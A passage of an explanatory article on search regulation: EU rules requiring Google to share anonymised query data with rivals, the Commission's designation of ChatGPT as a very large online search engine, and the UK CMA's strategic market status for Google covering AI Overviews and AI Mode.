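Anonymisation has removed much of the data a small search engine needs. Google's European dataset left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months, so that nobody could be identified from an unusual search. DuckDuckGo, which wants the data, complained that this excluded about 99% of queries. The Cliqz experiment suggests that the loss matters, because it was on rare queries that Cliqz fell behind Google.

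The law gives this right to "online search engines", a term that may or may not cover chatbots. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what data Google must share, how Google should anonymise it, and whether chatbot providers are eligible.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 120 million there for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Google Search and Bing have been in the same category since 2023. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and pay for independent audits.

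The designation does not entitle OpenAI to Google's data or establish that ChatGPT has replaced Google. But the two laws define an online search engine in almost the same words, so the Commission would find it awkward to impose a search engine's duties on ChatGPT under one law and deny it the benefits under the other.

In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google without having to prove a violation. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

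In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its ordinary results. Mehta had refused a similar request because the request was unrelated to Google's illegal contracts. The CMA did not need such a connection, so it could directly address the loss of visits that Agarwal and Sen measured.

The British boundary may be hard to maintain because it follows Google's current products. Someone can ask the same question in AI Mode or the Gemini app and get a similar answer. If Google moved people from AI Mode to the Gemini app, their questions would fall outside the British rules until the CMA widened them. Mehta's restrictions on contracts already cover both products.
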